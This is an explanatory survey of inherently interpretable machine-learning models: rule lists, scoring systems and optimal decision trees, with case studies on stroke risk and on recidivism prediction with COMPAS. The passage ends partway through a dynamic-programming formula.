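# Inherently interpretable machine-learning models since 2015

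## What is an inherently interpretable model, and what came before 2015?

An inherently interpretable model is a predictive model whose makers restrict its form during training so that people can follow how it computes a prediction from its inputs. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a table of points that a doctor adds up at the bedside. The opposite is a black box, a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

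Most models of either sort come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a model to past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label, such as whether the patient later had a stroke. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and training searches a family of candidate models for one with a low average loss. A low loss on the training data proves little, because a model can memorise those cases. Researchers therefore usually divide their cases at random, train on one part and measure error on the rest, the test data. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that because both parts come from the same source, the test cannot show how a model will perform when circumstances change.

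A common accuracy measure for models that output a probability or a score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A definition by constraint

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as follows:

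minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here F is the family of candidate models, f is one of them, and zᵢ is the i-th of n training cases. The first term is the average loss, which ordinary machine learning minimizes without the penalty or the constraint. The penalty grows with features that make the model harder to follow, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree, and the constant C sets how much loss the modeller will accept to reduce it. The model must always satisfy the constraint, which might require whole-number coefficients or that predicted risk never fall as blood pressure rises.

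*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a special case of this trade-off in which the loss is the fraction of training cases the model gets wrong, the penalty is the number of rules or leaves, and C is 0.01. An extra rule or leaf is then worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

The choice of penalty depends on the data. For tabular data (rows and columns in which each column is meaningful by itself), it usually includes sparsity, meaning the use of few features, rules, leaves or non-zero coefficients. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because using only a handful of pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution to their formula may still be too obscure to use, and they recommend producing several candidates and letting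 experts in the field choose. Experiments are still needed to find out whether people understand the resulting models.

Post hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) list the common forms: scores for the influence of each feature, descriptions of how a decision could have changed, similar examples, and surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate the black box. Some of these methods work without access to the model's internals, by sending it inputs and collecting the outputs.

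Rudin objects to this approach partly on logical grounds. If a simple explanation agreed with the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box, so an explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong in some cases. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a user cannot tell whether a particular case falls in the other 10%. Agreement also does not guarantee faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both features correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has used, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who relied on that surrogate would conclude that the model flags people for being black, although its computation does not use race.

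This argument applies most strongly to surrogates, because users treat them as stand-ins for the whole model. It is weaker against methods that only report how predictions vary with a feature, which Rudin suggests calling summaries of predictions. Lipton was more willing to defend post hoc explanation. People also explain their own decisions after the fact, perhaps through a process separate from the one that produced the decision, and others still find these explanations useful. Post hoc methods also leave the underlying model's accuracy unchanged.

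### Three things a person might understand

Lipton complained that researchers often called models interpretable in papers without defining the word, and proposed three senses of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, which provably converges to a unique solution for linear models. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

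A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The process of training a linear model on ten thousand features is well understood, but nobody could work through the resulting model by hand. A deep tree may have thousands of nodes even though any one case passes through only a dozen, so Lipton suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Decomposability can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a reader who interprets that weight on its own may draw the wrong conclusion.

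Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A large enough linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The definition by Rudin and colleagues avoids this objection because it depends on how a model is constrained rather than on its family, so a nine-leaf tree may qualify where a nine-hundred-leaf tree does not. But the definition is vague in the same way as Lipton's "reasonable" time. Lipton thought the limits of human cognition would keep disagreement about what is reasonable within several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range.

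Later writers have kept the three senses without settling how they relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review, arranges them as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can trace a five-leaf tree in seconds even if it came from a random search that offers no guarantee about what it will find next time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three senses and calls interpretability ill-defined.

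### Weighted sums, curves and points

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of features, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Logistic regression uses the same sum for yes-or-no outcomes, setting it equal to log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of a yes. Each feature gets a single weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount to the sum at 20 as at 80. That makes the model easy to read but often wrong, for instance when both the very young and the very old are at high risk.

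Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, loosened this restriction by replacing each term βⱼxⱼ with a smooth function sⱼ(xⱼ), so that the logistic version becomes log[p/(1 − p)] = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + sₚ(xₚ). The procedure estimates the shape of each curve from the data. At each value of a feature, it fits a short straight line to the neighbouring cases and records the line's height at that value. Wider neighbourhoods give smoother curves. It estimates the curves one at a time and repeats the cycle until they barely change. Because each feature still contributes separately, a reader can plot its curve and see what it adds at every value.

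Practitioners had meanwhile simplified the weighted sum by hand, assigning whole-number points to a few facts and adding up the points. Rudin traces this practice back at least to 1928, when the criminologist Burgess created a parole-violation score that gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The score was unfair, but because it was transparent, people could see the prejudice in it.

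Medicine has hundreds of such scores. A well-known one is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). The maximum is six, and a doctor can do the sum from memory. Its designers merged two existing schemes. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001) then tested all three on the records of 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin. CHADS₂ separated patients well, with an AUC of 0.82, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes. The stroke rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 per point, from 1.9 per 100 patient-years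 at a score of 0 to 18.2 at a score of 6. Only 94 patients had strokes, so the figure for the highest score is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5 to 27.4.

### Trees and rules

Decision trees and rule learners promised a faster way to build expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules. From the 1970s, engineers had collected these rules by interviewing specialists. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the yield of such interviews at a few rules per person per day, when a complex task might require thousands. The new methods learned rules from examples instead, and the rules had to be readable because people maintained the systems that used them.

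Quinlan's program ID3 builds a tree from the top down. It first measures how mixed a group of cases is. For p positive and n negative cases, the measure is the entropy

I(p, n) = −[p/(p + n)] log₂[p/(p + n)] − [n/(p + n)] log₂[n/(p + n)]

which is 0 bits when all cases share a label and 1 bit for an even mixture. For each feature, ID3 computes how far a split on that feature would lower the average entropy, a quantity known as the information gain. It splits on the feature with the largest gain and repeats the procedure inside each branch. Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, with an entropy of 0.940 bits. Splitting on the weather outlook gains 0.246 bits, on humidity 0.151, on wind 0.048 and on temperature 0.029, so outlook goes at the root. Overcast mornings are then all suitable, humidity settles the sunny ones and wind the rainy ones.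 The finished tree has five leaves and never uses temperature.

CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, also grows trees from the top down, then prunes branches that do not help. Morgan and Sonquist had described a tree-growing algorithm in 1963, before either program.

Rule learners developed over the same period. AQ, which Michalski introduced in 1969, starts from one positive case, the seed, and looks for a combination of conditions that fits the seed and no negative case. It keeps the best such rule, sets aside the cases that the rule covers and starts again from a new seed. Because AQ's rules had to fit the training data perfectly, it handled noisy data poorly. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) dropped that requirement. CN2 keeps several promising combinations as it searches, tests whether each could be due to chance, and accepts some errors in exchange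 for shorter rules.

CN2 produces a rule list, an ordered series in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A rule list can express a general pattern by placing its exceptions first. Rivest (1987) had already studied this form in *Learning Decision Lists*, proving that lists whose rules have at most k conditions can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more. He also proved that, for a fixed k, an algorithm can find in polynomial time a list that fits all the examples, if one exists, though the list may not be short. Clark and Niblett noted that rule lists can be hard to read because the meaning of a rule in the middle depends on every rule above it. In an unordered set, each rule can be read on its own, but there has to be a way to resolve conflicts between rules.

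The most refined of these learners was RIPPER, which Cohen (1995) introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* to handle large, noisy datasets. RIPPER grows each rule one condition at a time on two-thirds of the remaining cases, prunes it on the other third before starting the next rule, and then revises the finished set. Its error was equal to or lower than that of C4.5rules, Quinlan's later rule learner, on 22 of 37 test problems. It improved speed more than accuracy. Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would take about 79 years of processor time on half a million noisy examples. IREP, RIPPER's predecessor, took about seven minutes, and RIPPER scales almost as well.

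### How greedy splitting fails

These programs use greedy search, which means they make the choice that looks best at each step and don't revisit it, except for pruning and minor tidying at the end. Quinlan explained that there are too many possible trees to check them all for the simplest correct one, except in small problems, and acknowledged that ID3 may overlook better trees. A 1976 proof showed that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

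A greedy tree learner can miss an accurate tree even on a dataset of four points. Suppose the points cover every combination of two binary features, and the label is 1 when exactly one feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two points are positive and two are negative, so the entropy is 1 bit. Splitting on either feature puts one positive and one negative point in each branch, so the entropy stays at 1 bit and the gain is zero. A learner that stops when no split reduces entropy will return a single leaf and misclassify half the points. But a tree that splits on one feature and then the other classifies all four correctly, because the second split gains a full bit after the first.

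A learner that splits regardless would stumble on the right tree here, but an irrelevant feature is enough to throw it off. Suppose the data contain each point twice, along with a third feature that has nothing to do with the label:

| First feature | Second feature | Label | Third feature in the two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
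| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

By chance, three of the five cases with a 1 in the third column are positive, compared with one of the three cases with a 0. Splitting on the third feature therefore gains about 0.05 bits, while splitting on either of the two features that matter still gains nothing. ID3 therefore puts the useless feature at the root and must learn the real pattern separately in each branch. The resulting greedy tree has seven leaves when four would be enough. It is also less accurate. A new case with the values 0, 1, 0 should be positive, but the tree labels it negative because no training case had those values.

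The same thing happens on less contrived data, such as Monk 2, a classic test problem for which Rudin and colleagues compare two trees. CART's tree has 16 leaves and classifies 69.4% of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, a recent algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine leaves that classifies 73.2% correctly. One dataset is not enough to establish how common such gaps are. Rudin and colleagues object more generally that a greedy learner gives no indication of how large the gap is, so a user with a poor tree cannot tell whether trees suit the problem badly or the search was bad.

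### Why interest revived

By the mid-2010s, courts, hospitals and lenders were using predictive models whose workings the people affected could not inspect. Rudin's 2018 paper drew on complaints about these models to argue for replacing them in high-stakes decisions rather than explaining them. One complaint concerns data entry. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 inputs will contain an error, and COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts consult on bail and parole, has about that many inputs. Another is that models can make errors nobody notices. Radiology researchers found that their neural network was relying on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which identified the machine rather than the disease. Rudin acknowledges that a post hoc explanation would also have exposed that mistake, so the case is stronger evidence against unexamined black boxes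 than for interpretable models in particular.

The positive part of the argument comes from Rudin's work on New York's power grid. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), Rudin recalled starting with a black box that recommended repairs that made no sense. When very simple models replaced it, the utility's engineers could read them, spot what was wrong and correct the data, and accuracy rose above that of any black box they had used. According to the 2018 paper, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, so the improvement came from the corrected data. This is one researcher's account of one project, but the mechanism is plausible wherever records are messy and experts are available to read the model.

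Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals would matter little if interpretable models were usually worse, but Rudin holds that on tabular data they usually are not. Lipton, however, had already worried that demanding transparency could win doctors' trust in the short term but sacrifice better health care in the long term.

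This work would have made little progress if greedy search had remained the only practical way to fit a small model. Selecting features means deciding whether to keep each one, and 30 features allow more than a billion subsets. Integer programming, which optimises over whole-number choices, handles such problems by branch and bound, an exact search that discards groups of candidates once a bound proves that none can beat the best found so far. Vidal and Ferry report that the leading solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to the present, through better algorithms and hardware combined. In 2016 Bertsimas and colleagues used such a solver to find provably optimal sparse linear regressions on problems with hundreds to a few thousand features. The worst cases are still as hard as before, and in 2021 Rudin and colleagues judged that general-purpose solvers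 were still slower for decision trees than the best search algorithms written specially for the task.

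## How does a computer find the best short list of if-then rules?

A five-line rule list is short enough to memorise, but finding the best one is hard. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 25 billion possible five-line lists, because the order of the rules matters. Greedy learners such as RIPPER avoid this search by choosing one rule at a time. Since 2015, researchers have developed methods that evaluate whole lists, either by sampling many of them or by running an exact search that ends with a proof that none is better.

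### Sampling whole lists

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, took the sampling approach. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, first uses a standard data-mining algorithm to collect every combination of yes-or-no features, such as "diabetes and heart disease", that occurs often enough in the data and has no more than a set number of parts. The computer then builds the list by choosing and ordering only these combinations, which is a much smaller task than considering every way to split the data.

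Next, a prior gives each possible list a probability before the computer looks at any outcomes. The user chooses roughly how many rules the list should have and roughly how many conditions each rule should have. Under the prior, the number of rules follows a Poisson distribution, which spreads probability over the whole numbers around a chosen average, and the number of conditions in each rule follows another. Each rule's if-part is then a random choice from the candidates with that many conditions. Setting both numbers low makes short lists of short rules more probable.

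The likelihood measures how well a list fits the outcomes. Each case belongs to the first rule that applies to it, and each rule has an unknown probability for every label. The method averages over all possible values of these probabilities, weighting them by a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities). The result is the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

p(labels | list) ∝ Πⱼ [ Πₗ Γ(Nⱼₗ + αₗ) ] / Γ( Σₗ (Nⱼₗ + αₗ) )

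Here Nⱼₗ is the number of cases with label l that rule j captures, αₗ acts like a number of imaginary cases added in advance, and Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a positive whole number n. Letham and colleagues set every αₗ to 1. With two labels, a rule that captures a positive and b negative cases then contributes a factor of a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Ten positive cases and no negative ones give 1/11, while five of each give 1/2,772, so the likelihood is much higher for rules that separate the labels cleanly.

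Multiplying a list's prior by its likelihood gives, up to a constant, its posterior probability given the data. There are too many lists to compute this for all of them, so the computer takes a random walk. At each step it proposes moving a rule to a new position, adding a rule or removing one. It readily accepts improvements and sometimes accepts changes for the worse, at rates that make the walk visit each list in proportion to its posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran three walks from different starting points and checked that they agreed. They reported the most probable of the visited lists whose length and rule size were close to average.

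For passengers on the *Titanic*, they obtained this list:

| Rule | Chance of survival | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If male and adult | 21% | 19–23% |
| Else if third class | 44% | 38–51% |
| Else if first class | 96% | 92–99% |
| Else | 88% | 82–94% |

The 44% is the survival rate for women and children in third class, not for third class as a whole, because the first rule has already removed the men. Clark and Niblett had warned of this problem, which can mislead a hasty reader even in a four-line list.

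The main application was a replacement for CHADS₂, the bedside stroke score. Letham and colleagues used the insurance records of 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. From 4,148 factors (every drug and medical condition in the records, plus age and sex), they obtained about 2,200 candidate conditions for the rules. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. The comparison included CHA₂DS₂-VASc (an extended version of CHADS₂), C5.0 (a later tree learner by Quinlan) and two black-box methods, random forests (which combine many trees) and support vector machines.

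| Model | Mean AUC | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, average over all sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 minutes |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 minutes |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, single list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 303 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 minutes |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 3 minutes |
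| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | none |

The single list has seven lines and clearly beat both the greedy trees and the scores that doctors use. Part of its lead over CHADS₂ may arise because the list, unlike CHADS₂, was built from the same database as the test patients. Among the 4,218 men alone, the lead shrank to an AUC of 0.738 against 0.730, well within the variation between test groups. Averaging over all the sampled lists matched the random forest and raised AUC by about 0.02 over the single list, but nobody could follow a prediction made that way.

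Letham and colleagues also tested their method on a problem with a known answer, deciding whether X had won a finished game of noughts and crosses. It found all eight winning lines and made no errors, whereas CART got 90% of boards right and C5.0 got 94%. However, they had set the prior to favour lists of about eight rules with three conditions each, which is the form of the correct answer. With real data, nobody knows that form in advance, and a random walk cannot prove that it has found the best list.

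### Proving that no list is better

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, supplied that proof with CORELS, a branch-and-bound search. CORELS also starts from mined conditions, but it scores a list d with K rules by

R(d) = (training errors of d) / n + C · K

where n is the number of cases and C the penalty per rule. The final "else" line is free. Each rule predicts the majority label among the cases it captures, so the computer only has to decide which conditions to use and in what order.

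CORELS arranges the possible lists in a prefix tree. The root is the empty list, and each branch adds one rule to the end, so the path from the root to any node gives the opening rules of a list, called its prefix. Every longer list with that prefix lies below that node. If the computer can show that none of those lists could be the best, it can skip them all.

It can often do so because each case goes to the first rule that applies, so later rules cannot correct a prefix's mistakes. The share of all cases that the prefix gets wrong, plus the penalty for its rules, is therefore a lower bound on the score of every list that begins with it. Suppose C is 0.01, the best list so far scores 0.20, and a three-rule prefix gets 180 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its bound is 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21, which is worse than 0.20, so CORELS discards the prefix and all its extensions.

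Other bounds remove more of the tree. If the prefix had misclassified 165 cases, its bound would be 0.195, and the list that stops there might still be the best. But any extension needs at least one more rule, which raises the bound to 0.205, so CORELS can drop the extensions. CORELS can also drop any rule that correctly classifies fewer than 1% of all cases, because the rule's penalty is larger than any reduction in error it could bring. Prefixes with the same rules in different orders capture the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest errors. And when cases have identical features but different labels, any list must misclassify at least the minority, so CORELS adds those unavoidable errors to the bound.

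The search ends when no prefix is left to examine. The best list found then comes with a certificate of optimality, a guarantee that no other list scores lower. If the user stops early, the remaining bounds still limit how far the current list's score can be from the best. The guarantee holds only for the training data, penalty and candidate conditions used, so a different list could do better on new cases.

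For the crime data described below, with 122 candidate conditions, CORELS completed the full search in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimated that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. Without the bound for identical cases, the search was still unfinished after more than two hours and had used about 250 gigabytes of memory. CORELS typically found the best list within seconds and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better.

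### Three rules against COMPAS

The crime data came from the news organisation ProPublica. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) collected the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants, and it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

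Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on the 6,907 complete records, with a penalty of 0.005 per rule. In most of ten training runs it produced this list or a close equivalent:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Else if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
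4. Else predict none.

The lists were right about 66.5% of the time on held-out cases. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted 5 or above as predicting a new charge. The difference amounts to three or four people in a test set of about 690. The accuracy of random forests did not differ significantly from that of CORELS either. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

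This is good evidence that the roughly 130 questions behind COMPAS add little to a yes-or-no prediction of new charges in Broward County. It is weaker evidence for exact search, because the greedy methods CART, C4.5 and RIPPER did as well as CORELS within the margin of error. Exact search added a certificate that no other list built from those conditions would have achieved a better balance of training error and length. The random forest received only a few basic facts about each person, so the result does not show how it would have done with richer records. Accuracy at a single cut-off also does not measure how well COMPAS ranks people across its ten levels.

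The comparison is less conclusive about fairness. The rule lists did not use race, but their errors had the same racial pattern as those of COMPAS, with more false alarms for black defendants and more missed cases among white defendants. Angelino and colleagues pointed out that black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes versus 2.6), and suggested that this might explain the pattern in COMPAS too. But Angwin and colleagues had already adjusted for age, gender, criminal history and later offending, and still found COMPAS 45% more likely to predict a future crime for black defendants. Such a gap can therefore arise without race as an input, but the comparison cannot establish the source of the gap in COMPAS because its formula is secret.

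A more basic problem is that the outcome is a new charge, which is not the same as a new crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the bias enters through both the count of prior offences and the label the model learns to predict. A model that reproduces the bias will look accurate because the test uses the same records. Vidal and Ferry list historical data and labelling practices among the usual sources of unfairness. A readable list does let a defendant or judge see that three and four prior offences lead to different predictions, and argue about whether they should.

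A modeller can also build a fairness requirement into the search. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, modified CORELS so that it accepts a list as the new best only if a chosen measure of unfairness stays below a limit. One such measure is the gap in false positive rates:

| P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) |

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the recorded outcome and A the group. They reported better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than earlier interpretable methods achieved. But false positive rates depend on the recorded outcome, so biased arrest records would distort the fairness measure as well. Another of their six measures, statistical parity, avoids this by comparing only how often each group receives a positive prediction. The price is that it ignores any real difference in the outcome.

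### Lists that put the highest risk first

The first line of the stroke list covers the patients at highest risk (58.9%), but the risks do not fall steadily after that. The lowest risk, 4.6%, is on the second-to-last line, for remaining patients aged 70 or under, while the last line gives 8.7% for everyone else. Falling rule lists, which Wang and Rudin introduced in 2015, prevent this by requiring the risk to fall from each line to the next. The first few rules then cover the highest-risk cases.

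The extra requirement makes exact search harder. CORELS relies on a proof that each rule must cover enough cases, which compares the list with and without that rule. Deleting a rule from a falling list passes its cases to later lines, which can break the required order, so the proof no longer works. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two earlier algorithms for falling rule lists relied on random sampling and could not guarantee the best result.

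Babbar and colleagues extended the idea to trees. In a falling tree, when a question leads to a leaf on one side and more questions on the other, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of any leaf on the other side. Their algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each question that leads to more questions on both sides. A high penalty forces the tree into the shape of a list. The falling requirement also speeds up the search. If a split creates a group with a higher risk than the last leaf above it, some leaf in that group must break the rule, so GRAVITree can reject the split. It returns the Rashomon set, which is all the falling trees that score within a small margin of the best, but a shortcut in how it stores partial results makes the search slightly inexact.

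The falling trees had a lower average test error than falling lists from the same algorithm on 18 of 21 datasets, a higher error on two and the same error on one. On the Broward County data, the error was 33.1% for the trees and 34.9% for the lists. The lists needed fewer questions than the trees to reach a decision on positive cases in all but one dataset. This comparison probably understates how well lists can perform, because GRAVITree's lists use only one feature per line, whereas the original falling rule lists could combine several.

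### Rule sets

The order of rules in a rule set does not matter, because a case is positive if any rule applies. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed interpretable decision sets, a variant in which different rules can predict different labels. Two rules may then assign conflicting labels to the same case, so the training objective penalises overlap between rules as well as the number and length of the rules.

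Mining candidate rules in advance can leave out good ones, but listing every possible rule is hopeless. With 30 yes-or-no features, a rule can require each one to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives about 200 trillion rules. Vidal and Ferry describe how Dash and colleagues (2018) and Lawless and colleagues (2023) dealt with this. They choose rules by solving an integer program:

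minimise Σ ξᵢ (over positive cases) + Σᵢ Σₖ uₖ (over negative cases i and the rules k that cover them)

subject to ξᵢ + Σₖ uₖ ≥ 1 for every positive case i (over the rules that cover it), and Σₖ cₖuₖ ≤ γ

Here uₖ is 1 if the set includes rule k, ξᵢ is 1 if the set misses positive case i, cₖ is the complexity of rule k, and γ is the total complexity allowed. The objective only approximates the number of errors, because a negative case that three rules wrongly cover adds three to the total instead of one.

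Column generation solves this without listing every rule. The computer starts with a small pool of rules and solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which it may select fractions of rules. The solution gives each case a weight that measures how much a new rule would gain by covering it. A second optimisation, called the pricing problem, uses these weights to look for a rule outside the pool that would improve the objective. The computer adds that rule and repeats both steps until no such rule exists, then chooses whole rules from the pool. This final choice can miss the best set, because that set may include a rule that would not have improved the fractional solution and so never entered the pool. Comparing the result with the fractional solution still gives an upper limit on how far it falls short of the best set.

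### How far the methods scale, and the need for bins

Exact search handles many cases better than many features. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on more than half a million training records of New York police stops, but with only 28 candidate conditions. The number of possible conditions grows exponentially with the number of features, and closely correlated features make it hard to rule out alternatives. A smaller penalty per rule also slows the search. On a smaller set of police stops with 46 conditions, the search took 0.6 seconds with a penalty of 0.04, 70 seconds with 0.01, and about 27 minutes with 0.0025, where the best lists had six to ten rules. Sampling handled the 2,200 conditions in the stroke study, but it could not prove that its list was the best.

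All these methods need yes-or-no features. A number such as age has to be split into a few ranges first, because otherwise every possible range would be a separate candidate, and sixty different ages allow more than 1,800 ranges. Letham and colleagues cut age at 50, 60, 70 and 80. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five to distinguish among people under 26, and two of those new groups appear in the list above.

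The choice of bins therefore shapes the model before the search starts, and a certificate of optimality applies only to the chosen cut points. Binning also makes predictions change abruptly at those points. For example, the Broward County list classifies a 22-year-old with two prior offences as likely to face a new charge, but not a 23-year-old with the same record.

### Rules from a pretrained network

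All the methods so far start from scratch on each dataset. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) instead trained a neural network once, on randomly generated logical formulas, to produce rule sets for datasets it had never seen. The network, called Neural Rule Inducer, ignores feature names and describes each condition by statistics, such as how often it holds among positive and negative cases and how often it occurs alongside other conditions. From these statistics, it produces up to eight rules in parallel, in about 12 milliseconds even with 512 features.

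So far the network gives up a good deal of accuracy for its speed. Phua tested it on 14 standard datasets, training each method on about 20% of the data and splitting every numerical feature at its median. The network averaged 69.7% accuracy, against 75.5% for RIPPER, 79.8% for a decision tree and 82.7% for an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one learned curve per feature. Its best result relative to the other methods was on the diabetes dataset, where it predicted the disease in people with above-median glucose and age. That rule was right 68.0% of the time, more often than any competitor, but always answering "no diabetes" would be right about 65% of the time.

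The network was more accurate than RIPPER when many labels were wrong. Flipping 30% of the labels at random in synthetic data lowered the network's accuracy from 92.3% to 87.4% and RIPPER's from 98.4% to 70.3%. The network recovered the exact formula in 99.5% of tests when the answer was a single condition, but in only 24% when it was four rules of three conditions each. Its rule sets can also be longer than the diabetes example suggests, averaging about seven rules of three conditions in one set of tests. A person can still check such a rule set by hand, but the network that produced it is a black box and does not guarantee that the rule set is the best or shortest possible.

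## Are optimal decision trees better than greedily grown ones?

To avoid the poor early splits of greedy learners, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, adapted the bounds in CORELS from rule lists to trees. They score a tree T by

R(T) = (training errors of T) / n + λ · (number of leaves of T)

where n is the number of cases and λ the penalty per leaf, and they look for the tree with the lowest score. Other methods replace the penalty with a limit on the number of leaves, or on the depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path from the root to a leaf.

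Trees are much harder to search than rule lists. A tree is either a single leaf or a question about one feature with a smaller tree under each answer, and the smaller trees don't need that feature again. The number of trees of depth up to d on p yes-or-no features is therefore T(p, d) = 1 + p · T(p − 1, d − 1)², with T(p, 0) = 1. For 20 features and a depth of up to four, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives this number as about 8.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion trees a second would need about 265 years to check them all. The same features allow about 1.9 billion rule lists of up to four rules with one or two conditions each.

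Finding the best tree of limited size is also NP-hard, but Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and does not make practical problems intractable. Researchers have made progress on these problems in two main ways.

### Integer programming

Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) formulated learning a whole tree as one integer program. In such a program, one set of 0-or-1 variables records which feature each node tests, and another records which leaf each case reaches. Constraints force each case down the branches that match its features. A general-purpose solver then minimises the errors plus a penalty for complexity. The program grows quickly. With 1,000 cases and 16 possible leaves, it needs 16,000 variables just to record where the cases go.

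Bertsimas and Dunn reported that their trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on new cases than CART trees with the same depth limit. The evidence was weaker than this result suggests. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that the solver ran out of time on larger problems before it could prove its trees optimal, and that the tests on artificial data used either 100 cases or trees of depth two. Hu and colleagues found trees in the published figures that were clearly not optimal, but could not find the cause because the code was not public.

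BinOCT, which Verwer and Zhang published in 2019, was much faster, partly because it considers only complete trees, in which every path from root to leaf has the same length. Only one of the 429 tree shapes with eight leaves is complete. BinOCT therefore sometimes adds leaves that only fill out the shape.

### Dynamic programming

The faster methods use dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and stores their answers. It suits trees because, once a question has divided the cases, the best subtree for one group does not depend on what happens in the other. Let V(D, d) be the lowest cost for a group of cases D when each path may ask at most d more questions. Then

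V(D, d) = min{ γ + min(n⁺, n⁻), min over f of [V(D with f, d − 1) + V(D without f, d − 1)] }

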